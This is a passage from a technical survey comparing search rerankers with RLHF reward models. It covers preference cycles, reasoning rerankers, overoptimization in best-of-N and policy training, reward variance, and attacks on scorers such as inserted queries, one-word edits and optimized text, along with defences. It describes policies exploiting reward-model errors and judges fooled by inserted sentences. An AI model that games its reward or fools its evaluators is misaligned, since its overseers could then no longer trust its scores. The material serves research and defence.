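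Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles they built from a dataset with ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Preference embeddings correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons, while scalar models predicted 50% to 63%. A scalar score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the test mainly confirms the mathematics. It doesn't show how common cycles are in real preference data.

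### Limits of the more general model

Two entries can represent the cycle but not a fourth summary that beats all three. On the circle, a response beats only those less than 180° ahead of it, and no half of the circle contains A, B and C. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four or more entries can represent some cycles together with a dominant response. They also prove that for any fixed number of entries, there is a cycle for which this is impossible. They propose adding an ordinary scalar:

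s = r(y) − r(y′) + the skew-symmetric product.

The product is bounded because the vectors have length 1, so a large enough scalar can place the fourth summary above the others.

More freedom can also make a model harder to estimate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways to estimate preferences among K responses when the true preferences follow a scalar reward. One method estimates each pair separately. The other fits one reward per response, so every comparison involving a response helps to estimate its reward. The error bound for separate estimation is larger by a factor that grows like √K. With 16 responses and 100 judgments per pair, the paper's formulas bound the largest error in any preference probability at 0.21 for separate estimation and 0.09 for fitted rewards, with 95% confidence. These are upper bounds, and a neural preference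 embedding also shares information between pairs, so its disadvantage may be smaller.

### Results on benchmarks and in trained policies

On RewardBench, the embeddings of Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2B model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8B model. Huang and colleagues found smaller differences on the newer RewardBench 2, where the model mostly picks the best of four responses. At 2B, the scalar model scored 55.9, the best embedding 56.4 and the best hybrid 57.6. At 8B, the scores were 70.1, 70.1 and 71.0. Versions of the 8B hybrid with one component removed scored between 70.0 and 71.3, so the full hybrid's lead at that size may be noise.

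Picking the better of two responses, or the one correct response out of four, doesn't require cyclic preferences, so a scalar score for each response could in principle do it perfectly. The gains from judging candidates together must therefore mostly come from something else, such as easier training.

Results for the policies conflict. Every policy in the table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo judged their responses against its own. SPPO (*self-play preference optimization*) trains a policy to favor responses that tend to beat its other responses. GPO, Zhang and colleagues' variant of SPPO, uses preference scores instead of probabilities. The last two rows come from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026).

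| Training method | Preference model | Scalar: length-adjusted win rate | Embedding: length-adjusted win rate | Scalar: response length | Embedding: response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2B | 40.0 | 36.1 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO | 8B | 42.6 | 39.5 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO | 2B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO | 8B | 40.4 | 39.0 | 1,969 | 3,249 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 2B | 39.9 | 51.1 | 1,925 | 1,699 |
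| Online reinforcement learning | 8B | 41.9 | 56.5 | 1,893 | 1,600 |

In the first four rows, the embedding-trained policies had higher win rates before the adjustment for length, but lower ones after it. They had learned to write longer responses, which the judge is known to favour.

Besides changing the preference model, Umer and colleagues changed how its scores are combined. For each pair of vector entries, their method averages a response's scores against the rest of the group and rescales the averages to a common spread. It then adds up the results for the three pairs. A controller reduces the weight of any pair whose share of the variation grows too much. The win rate was 56.5 with the full method and 44.2 with only one pair of entries. Rescaling the pairs together rather than separately lowered the full method's win rate by about 4 points, and removing the controller lowered it by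 3.7.

This suggests that keeping several aspects of quality separate matters more than representing cycles. The averaging removes much of a cycle anyway. In a group with one copy each of A, B and C, every summary wins one comparison and loses one, so all three average zero. If most of the group is A, C has the highest average, so training shifts the policy towards C. Once most of the group is C, B has the highest average. Self-play methods instead aim for an equilibrium, which here is a policy that writes each summary a third of the time. Comparison with a scalar model that has three separate outputs, rescaled in the same way, would show whether the embeddings add anything, but Umer and colleagues don't include one in their baselines.

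Huang and colleagues report that policies trained with their hybrid preference model had a 46.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for the embedding model and 40.9% for the scalar model. All three preference models were 2B in size. The hybrid policy also used a different training schedule, which emphasized the scalar part early, so the preference model doesn't account for the whole gain.

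### Reasoning before scoring

A scorer can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score or an order. *The Overthinking Predicament*, an ICLR 2026 study, compared rerankers that do this with rerankers that do not, using pointwise and listwise models and both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The reasoning rerankers consistently did worse, both on the standard BEIR datasets and on BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning. The listwise reasoning rerankers fitted their training data better, but this did not improve their rankings on new data.

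The pointwise models had begun to label too many passages relevant. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) found a related problem: reasoning makes it harder for a model to give partly relevant passages intermediate scores. Suppose a direct reranker gives two passages probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A reasoning reranker that first concludes both are relevant may give both 0.99, which loses their order. Combining several reasoning runs did not match the direct reranker's performance.

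Longer reasoning also brings little benefit in listwise reranking, according to *Stop Overthinking* (2026). Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, found clearer gains from it on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of complex questions that require many searches. They used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as listwise rerankers, without training them for ranking. The table shows nDCG@5.

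| Candidates | 20B, low reasoning | 20B, medium reasoning | 120B, low reasoning | 120B, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 36.6 |
| 50 | 35.9 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The researchers also tried Qwen's 0.6B pointwise reranker, which answers only "yes" or "no". With 50 candidates, it raised the accuracy of a 20B search agent from 41.4% to 52.9%. The 20B listwise reranker raised it to 56.0%, so the smaller model achieved about four fifths of the larger one's gain.

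Difficult queries alone can't explain why the studies disagree, because reasoning also hurt on BRIGHT. Training may matter more, because a fine-tuned direct reranker has already learned from many labelled examples what counts as relevant, while a model without fine-tuning has to work this out for each query. The BrowseComp-Plus test also compares more reasoning with less, and doesn't include a run without reasoning.

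Wu reports that reward models that write critiques have become more popular because they can use large models' reasoning abilities and give more detailed feedback. Writing a critique should help most when the judge has to calculate something. Formenti and colleagues give an example that several preference models disagreed on strongly. Utensils come in packs of 30, with equal numbers of knives, forks and spoons, and the user needs 50 spoons. One response reaches the right answer, 5 packs, through muddled reasoning, while the other briefly and confidently says 17. A judge that first works out that each pack has 10 spoons can reject the second answer. Judging relevance to a search query rarely requires this kind of calculation.

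Search and RLHF also differ in their mix of right and wrong candidates. Suppose reasoning raises the share of right candidates that a judge accepts from 80% to 90%, but lowers the share of wrong ones it rejects from 90% to 80%. If 5 of 100 passages are relevant, the share of correct verdicts falls from 89.5% to 80.5%. If half of a policy's responses are right, the share of correct verdicts stays at 85%. The bias found in search would therefore reduce accuracy less in RLHF.

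Losing partial scores could do more damage, because a policy's responses are often similar in quality. If a pointwise judge reasons its way to "yes" for all 16 responses to a prompt, they all get the same reward, and a training method that compares each reward with the group's average learns nothing from that prompt. A pairwise judge avoids part of this problem because it can reason about two responses and pick one even if both are acceptable.

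## What happens when more candidates are scored

Reranking and best-of-N both improve at first as more candidates are scored, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good one. But each additional candidate may also be one that the scorer overrates, and past some number the top-scoring candidates can get worse. This happens in both search and RLHF, for partly different reasons.

### Reranking thousands of documents

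*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2025) tested rerankers on far longer candidate lists than usual. The first stage was either BM25 or one of two commercial bi-encoders, voyage-2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The paper included the bi-encoders because tests that use only BM25 as the first stage make reranking look better than it is. The four rerankers were open cross-encoders from Jina and BGE and closed models from Cohere and Voyage AI, which are probably cross-encoders too. Five of the eight datasets were public, including SciFact and two parts of BRIGHT. The other three contained company material on finance, manufacturing and software, and were included because developers often tune rerankers on the public benchmarks MS MARCO and BEIR.

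They cut texts to 512 tokens and the largest collections to about 10,000 documents. For each combination of first stage, reranker and dataset, they reranked the top K documents, for K from 10 to more than 5,000, and measured recall@10. The table shows how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Public datasets (60 combinations) | Company datasets (27 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking beats the first stage at some K | 85.0% | 88.9% |
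| It does, and never falls below the first stage | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It does, and recall is highest at the largest K | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It does, but recall is below the first stage at the largest K | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Reranking usually helped at some number of documents, but in about half of all combinations it ended up doing harm as more were scored, and the turning point varied. In the first version of their paper, Jacob and colleagues (2024) reported that reranking mostly helped with fewer than 100 documents and that recall fell dramatically beyond that. The number of documents could also change which reranker looked better. For example, Voyage AI's full model sometimes beat its lighter version with 50 documents but lost to it with 500.

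When the rerankers scored every document in the collection, the bi-encoders often had higher recall than the rerankers. The main exception to the decline was reranking BM25's results on the company datasets, which always helped and tended to help more as K grew. But text-embedding-3-large alone had about 1.5 times BM25's recall on those datasets, so a developer would gain more by replacing BM25 than by reranking its results.

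Some of the errors are irrelevant documents that have no apparent connection to the query but score above the right one. Jacob and colleagues call these *phantom hits*. For a query about how a molecule binds to a human protein, text-embedding-3-large ranked the right paper first. The BGE reranker ranked it 35th and put a trial of an exercise programme for older people third, although the first stage had ranked that trial 3,646th. For a query about children in Gabon with a rare syndrome, Cohere's reranker ranked a text about a dishwashing sink fourth. Jacob and colleagues looked for phantom hits among queries whose recall fell between K = 100 and K = 5,000, so the examples don't show how common they are. Their manual check suggested that missing relevance labels did not explain the phantom hits.

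One reranker, GPT-4o-mini, did keep improving. Jacob and colleagues had it reorder voyage-2's results in overlapping windows of 20, starting from the bottom of the list, and recall rose steadily as the number of documents increased from 50 to 1,000. The windows may partly explain this, because a text at the bottom of 1,000 documents has to finish in the top half of 99 windows in a row to reach the top ten, so a single lucky score isn't enough. But GPT-4o-mini is also a different kind of model from the cross-encoders and wasn't fine-tuned for ranking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the windows from that of the model.

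### Where other studies put the limit

Several later studies found that scoring more candidates stopped helping at much smaller depths. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small MiniLM reranker did worse with 100 candidates than with 10. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that monoT5 worked best with 50. With the reranker in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), a research agent's answers stopped improving or got worse after 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another. That reranker takes all the documents in one input, so the cause may be the input's length rather than the reranker overrating documents.

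Two other papers found gains from reranking more candidates, but neither tested more than 100, so their results don't contradict a decline at 1,000 or 5,000. Jacob and colleagues also found that reranking helped in roughly that range. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that deeper reranking tended to help search agents, with at most 50 candidates. Going from 10 to 20 of BM25's results with monoT5 raised one agent's accuracy by 6.8%. In *RidgeRank* (2026), which covers page images, Qwen's 0.6B reranker scored 60.8 with 5 candidates and 62.1 with 100, while the first stage alone scored 60.9. A better method, which combines the reranker's score with the first stage's, rose from 65.2 to 71.1 at 20 candidates and scored 70.5 at 100.

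In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied how reranking depth affects individual queries. They had GPT-4o-mini label about 54,000 query-passage pairs for 1,000 MS MARCO queries, then reranked up to 1,000 passages per query. Some queries kept improving with depth, some levelled off early, and others ended with a worse top ten than the first stage had produced. Choosing the best depth for each query would have improved the ranking by more than 7% while reranking a fifth as many passages on average. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of many depths after seeing the labels also takes advantage of chance errors in them. With SPLADE, a stronger first stage than BM25, the best depth for monoT5 averaged about 20. Another cross-encoder, monoELECTRA, mostly levelled off on SPLADE's results instead of getting worse.

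A strong first stage leaves less for the reranker to fix. In *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026), the same reranker raised nDCG@10 on a set of TREC queries by 0.197 over BM25 but by only 0.013 over the bi-encoder E5. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports that extending a bi-encoder's list from 50 to 100 documents added only eight known relevant query-document pairs and changed the final scores too little to measure reliably. When a longer list adds so few relevant documents, even a low rate of phantom hits can outweigh them.

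### How selection favours errors

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Quality and error contribute equally to the score on average, so a candidate that scores s has an expected quality of s/2. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. If m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the highest score is therefore √2 · m_N on average, and the winner's expected quality is half of that:

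√2 · m_N / 2 = 0.707 m_N.

With 100 candidates, m_N is 2.51, so the winner's average score is 3.55. Half of that is error, so the score is on average twice the winner's quality of 1.77. Scoring more candidates still helps, and with 1,000 the winner's expected quality rises to 2.29.

Ordinary noise therefore makes the gains smaller, but it can't make expected quality fall as more candidates are scored. That requires errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets an error big enough to beat every ordinary candidate, and these errors vary so much in size that the largest one wins whatever the candidates' quality. If any such candidates are present, the winner is a random one of them, with an expected quality of 0. The winner's overall expected quality is then 0.999^N × 0.707 m_N, where 0.999^N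 is the chance that no candidate gets a huge error.

| Candidates | m_N | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The last column peaks between 100 and 200 candidates and then shrinks towards zero. The same thing happens when the errors have a smoother heavy tail. If the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t², going from 100 to 10,000 candidates makes the largest error about ten times as big, while the highest quality grows by only about half. Eventually the candidate with the largest error wins, and since the errors are independent of quality, that candidate is no better than an average one.

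Reranking can do worse than this, because its candidates aren't random draws but have already been sorted by the first stage. A document at rank 3,000 is much less likely to be relevant than one at rank 30, but its score may be just as likely to contain a huge error. If one irrelevant document in 1,000 is a phantom hit, a list of 100 contains 0.1 of them on average and a list of 5,000 contains five, enough to fill half of the top ten. A reranker that ranks by luck also loses the good order that the first stage supplied, whereas a best-of-N winner chosen by luck is still as good as an ordinary response.

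### Overoptimization in best-of-N and policy training

Jacob and colleagues compare their result to best-of-N, where a large N can raise the reward without improving the response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of so many responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then used a proxy to select responses or to train a language model, and measured the gold score of the resulting responses.

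They expressed the amount of optimization as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from the starting policy. For best-of-N, it follows from N alone. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Selecting the best of N makes that response N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of log u for the winner is −1/N, so

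KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed these two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

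In the normal-error example, the winner's quality is 0.92 to 0.94 times d for N between 10 and 1,000. This is nearly a straight line, so β would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues also prove that normal errors can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens, as with a learned preference for length. The error then depends on the response's features and can push the gold score below its starting level, which the independent errors in the example can't do.

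Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Reinforcement learning required much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL of 6 doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

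The gold score also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preferences, and uses GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

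### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a share p of all possible responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

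σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that moves only K away from one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about other responses, so the best possible policy picks the best of about 2pM normal draws. The amount of preference data therefore limits the gain much as N does in best-of-N.

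With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the data limit is 3.6σ. A KL budget of 6.4 is enough to reach it, which corresponds to best-of-N with about 1,600 responses. Further optimization can't help and may do harm. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 31%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that a comparison provides no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize.

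The general form still fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N and for a method that reweights the policy's responses by their reward. It also fitted better than growth proportional to M or √M.

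Regularized versions of best-of-N lower suspicious scores to avoid large errors, for example when several reward models disagree about a response. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cautious scoring and averaging several reward models reduce overoptimization. In the example with rare huge errors, these methods would work only if the models overrated different responses. Gao and colleagues note that reward models are substantially correlated, which limits the benefit. This correlation also means that their own experiments may understate the problem, because the proxy and gold models may share some mistakes that people would notice.

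### Different causes and different remedies

Jacob and colleagues suspect that phantom hits come from training. A cross-encoder needs a separate run for every wrong passage, so developers may train it on fewer of them than a bi-encoder. In one example they give, developers used 16,384 random wrong passages per query to train the bi-encoder but only four to train the reranker. Rerankers mostly learn from hard negatives that a first stage has selected, so they may never learn to reject a text about dishwashing. Jacob and colleagues did not retrain a reranker to test this.

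If they are right, this failure should be rare in best-of-N, because a competent policy hardly ever answers a medical question with a text about sinks. The tests with mismatched prompts also showed that released reward models reliably score random responses lower. Best-of-N mostly exposes errors on responses that the policy already writes occasionally. Policy training goes further, because it keeps making overrated responses, such as the summaries with clause numbers, more common. The policy can end up writing responses that it would almost never have produced before training, even though nobody designed them to fool the reward model.

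The search remedies work because the collection stays the same. A developer can use a strong first stage, rerank only its top 20 to 100 results, and include the first stage's score in the final score. Training the reranker on wrong passages from deeper in the list, including some random ones, would address the suspected cause. Random passages alone would be a poor choice, since student models distilled on them were much worse at ranking than those trained on BM25's results.

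In RLHF, limiting N or penalizing KL works like a short candidate list, because it keeps the result close to what the system would have produced without the scorer. A developer can also choose N separately for each prompt. The KL penalty may be less useful than its popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, and it did not raise the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

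Collecting new preference data during training can move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider splitting the same total distance d into k rounds and training a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score increases by βd log k. At the original peak for reinforcement learning, the gold score is βd, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because splitting the distance into ever more rounds can't produce unlimited gains. Still, it shows why new comparisons from the current policy can help more than a stronger penalty, which only stops the policy sooner.

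### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that policy training depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as on the size of its errors. The paper defines *reward variance* as the variance of the reward over the current policy's responses to a prompt. If it is low, the policy receives almost no signal about which responses to make more likely.

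Suppose a policy is asked to summarize a rental contract. It writes a careful summary half the time and a careless one half the time, and almost never writes a poem.

| Response | Share of outputs | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful summary | 50% | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Careless summary | 50% | 0.80 | −0.5 |
| Poem | almost 0% | −1 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The other model ranks two correctly but wrongly prefers the poem to the careless summary. In training, however, the accurate model's scores differ from their average by 0.01 and the other model's by 0.5, so training with the less accurate model pushes the policy towards careful summaries 50 times as strongly. Rescaling all the scores wouldn't solve this, because most of the accurate model's range separates the summaries from a poem that the policy never writes.

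Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, measured by either the reward model's score or true quality, is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the variance is 0.0001 with the accurate model and 0.25 with the other, so the theorem's minimum time is about 14 times as long with the accurate model. For a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise true quality much faster. This is possible because the inaccurate model can still score the right response far above the ones the policy currently writes.

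Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, a policy improved more when trained on a proxy reward with high variance than on the true reward. Since the variance depends on the policy's outputs, a reward model that works well for one policy can improve another only slowly. A benchmark that measures only pair accuracy can't detect this.

Reranking a fixed list has no equivalent problem, because sorting uses only the order of the scores. A reranker that gives two passages 0.82 and 0.80 produces the same list as one that gives them 0.5 and −0.5. Best-of-N also uses only the order, so a developer may reasonably prefer one reward model for choosing among finished responses and another for training the policy. But high variance also carries a risk in training, because a reward model that strongly separates the policy's responses also moves the policy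 quickly towards any response it overrates.

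## Manipulated documents and exploited rewards

Web publishers profit when their pages rank higher, so search researchers have long studied texts written to fool a scorer. The attacks they have studied give some idea of where a reward model may be weak. The defences are less useful for reward models, because some assume an opponent who can change only part of a text.

### Inserted queries and irrelevant sentences

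An old trick to raise a document's search ranking is to repeat the words of a likely query in it. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested this on five bi-encoders, four cross-encoders and two language models acting as relevance judges. They inserted TREC queries into random MS MARCO passages and into strings of random words. They also inserted an irrelevant sentence into passages that answered the query. The table shows results for four of the models.

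| Scorer | Random passage, query once: ranked first | Scrambled words, query three times: ranked first | Relevant passage, irrelevant sentence: in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (bi-encoder) | 0.4% | 43.5% | 34.2% |
| E5 (bi-encoder) | 0.0% | 22.7% | 66.4% |
| MiniLM (cross-encoder) | 13.0% | 20.2% | 62.5% |
| monoT5-base (cross-encoder) | 7.6% | 32.8% | 57.3% |

BGE-base looks safer than MiniLM in the first column and more vulnerable in the second. However, the bi-encoders ranked the altered text against all 8.8 million passages, while the cross-encoders ranked it against only BM25's top 100. Coming first is never easier in the larger pool, so the first column favors the bi-encoders. In the second column, BGE-base would do at least as badly if it ranked only those 100 passages. But that result doesn't show that bi-encoders are more vulnerable in general, since a larger monoT5 cross-encoder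 put the scrambled text first in 39.0% of cases.

The judges instead tended to overlook irrelevant text in relevant passages. GPT-4o never gave its top score to a random passage with an inserted query, but when a relevant passage contained an irrelevant sentence, it gave the top score 53% of the time and one of its top two scores 98% of the time. Such a passage still answers the query, so a high relevance score isn't absurd, but a judge of chat responses should penalize an advertisement in the middle of an answer. In a separate test, GPT-4o still gave perfect scores to 41% of passages with hateful sentences, compared with 63% of those with random sentences of similar length. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

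### Small edits and optimized text

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) changed about one word per document, choosing a word close in meaning to the query as a whole. With access to the model's gradients, which show where a change affects the score most, the attack raised the document's rank in up to 91% of cases for a BERT cross-encoder and up to 65% for monoT5. Without that access, a simple rule worked in 44% to 57% of cases. A rise of even one place in a list of 100 counted as success, and the gradient-guided version gained 8 to 13 places on average. PRADA, an older method that replaces several words with synonyms, succeeded in 97% of cases on one set of queries with BERT, but it altered about 12% of the text.

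An attacker who has an embedding model's parameters can also optimize a document until its vector is close to a query's. Similar queries have similar vectors, so one document can target many of them. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which a few such passages misled bi-encoders across whole groups of queries. The optimized text often reads as nonsense. Tamber and Lin note that filters can catch some of it by measuring how predictable the wording is, but that text with more carefully chosen words easily gets past them.

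### The same attack on both designs

A fair comparison would run one attack on a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder that share a language model, training data and candidates. Three papers come fairly close, but each also changes the language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, used four attacks that altered at most 5% of a document. The table shows how often they succeeded, in percent. (The paper's caption calls these figures defence success rates, but its text treats them as attack success rates.)

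| Attack | BERT cross-encoder | BGE bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated query words | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| Inserted text optimized to seem relevant | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Short optimized phrase | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| Synonyms | 78.6 | 35.7 |

The bi-encoder was more vulnerable to three of the attacks and much less vulnerable to synonyms. When Liu and colleagues counted the top 20 results instead of the top ten, the second attack worked better on the cross-encoder.

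Bigdeli and colleagues trained a language model to write sentences that promote a target document, using a MiniLM cross-encoder's rankings as feedback. They then tested the same altered documents on other scorers. On the TREC 2019 queries, 72% and 76% of the easier targets reached the top ten with two other cross-encoders, 54% with a Qwen3 bi-encoder and 41% with a reranker based on a large language model. These differences may reflect the feedback more than the scorers' designs, because sentences tuned on one cross-encoder probably transfer best to other cross-encoders.

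Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran the same automated searches against a bi-encoder, a reranker and a reward model. When the searches could use the model's gradients, they needed an average of 16 token swaps to put an irrelevant passage first with the bi-encoder and 62 with the reranker, even though the bi-encoder again ranked the whole collection. But the bi-encoder started from a BERT model with 110 million parameters and the reranker from a Qwen3 model with 600 million.

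Some weaknesses are specific to one implementation. T5 cross-encoders such as monoT5 put fixed wording around the query and document, where BERT cross-encoders use a special token. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) identifies this fixed wording as a point of attack. A language model judge that receives a written question about each response could have a similar weakness.

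These tests don't show that reading two texts together makes a scorer easier or harder to fool. The kind of attack and the scorer's training seem to matter at least as much.

### Search defences and their cost

One defence is to detect altered documents and remove them. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on passages with inserted queries and varied inserted sentences. It missed at most about 2% of altered passages on most collections, but 9% to 13% of the sentences inserted into COVID-19 papers. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary MS MARCO passages, which would be about 100,000 in the full collection. A second classifier, trained with only hateful inserted sentences, missed 12% to 26% of other inserted sentences and flagged 13% of ordinary posts about finance.

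*Adversarial training* instead changes the scorer. Developers alter texts during training and penalize the model when an alteration raises the score. In a variant called PGD, they shift the tokens' vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error and train it to rank correctly despite the shift.

RobustMask aims for a guarantee. It hides a random share of a document's words, scores the remaining text, and averages the scores of many such copies. If an attacker changes R of a document's T words and each copy keeps k words, the chance that a copy contains no changed word is

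C(T − R, k) / C(T, k).

Copies in which every changed word is hidden score the same as before the attack. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most the share of copies that still contain a changed word. When the tenth document leads the eleventh by more than that, the attack can't lift the eleventh into the top ten. For a 58-word passage with three changed words, all three are hidden in about 2% of copies if 30% of words are hidden, 21% if 60% are, and 72% if 90% are. Liu and colleagues tighten the bound by estimating how high the affected copies score, so their certificates are partly statistical. They certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text.

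The table compares accuracy on the TREC 2019 queries with the success of two attacks.

| Cross-encoder | nDCG@10 without attack | Repeated query words succeed | Synonyms succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without defence | 71.0 | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 66.8 | 73.8% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 71.7 | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 71.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Masking barely lowers accuracy here, but Liu and colleagues averaged over 50 to 200 copies of each document, and each copy requires a separate run. CertDR, an earlier certified method that averages over synonym replacements, lowered nDCG@10 from 71.2 to 66.1.

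Adversarial training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. With a different PGD setup, Tamber and colleagues raised the average nDCG@10 of their bi-encoder from 57.0 to 58.1 and that of their reranker from 61.5 to 62.2. The more serious problem was that protection against one attack often didn't extend to others. After the reranker was trained on inserted sentences, 0.2% of them raised its score, down from 21%, but it became slightly easier to fool with typos and word swaps. Stronger training against typos made inserted sentences raise its score more often. Combining four kinds of training gave the broadest protection, although most of the word-level attacks on the reranker still succeeded after enough attempts.

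### A document author and a policy

| | Document author | Policy in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Access to scores | Usually only the page's rank | A score for every response |
| Attempts | As many as the search engine allows | Hundreds of thousands per training run |
| Intent | To promote a particular message | None, but training favours whatever scores well |
| Limits on the text | It has to keep the message and look natural | A penalty for drifting from the starting model |

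In one of Tamber and colleagues' RLHF runs, the policy wrote four responses to each of 128 prompts per step for about 640 steps, so the reward model scored roughly 330,000 responses. Their automated attacks could try up to 131,000 versions of a single text, far more than the policy's four attempts per prompt. But the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a trick that raises its score on one prompt can spread to thousands of others, whereas a publisher who finds a trick has to apply it page by page.

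The policy also has more freedom than a search attacker, since it has no advertisement to preserve and can change every word. The penalty for drift makes strings of typos unlikely, so garbled text is probably less of a danger to reward models than some search attacks suggest. Fluent responses with faults that the reward model misses are a more likely problem, and search attacks that insert natural sentences are more similar to these.

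### Reward models under harmless rewording

A reward model can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. The accuracy of the ten leading reward models they tested dropped substantially, in many cases to below chance. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, right solutions always present the final answer in one format and wrong solutions in another. Swapping the two formats lowered a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently relied partly on the format.

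Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. With s for the human rating and ỹ for a paraphrase of response y, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where α sets the weight of consistency. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| RewardBench category | Standard: original texts | Standard: rewritten texts | Paraphrase training: original texts | Paraphrase training: rewritten texts |
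|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
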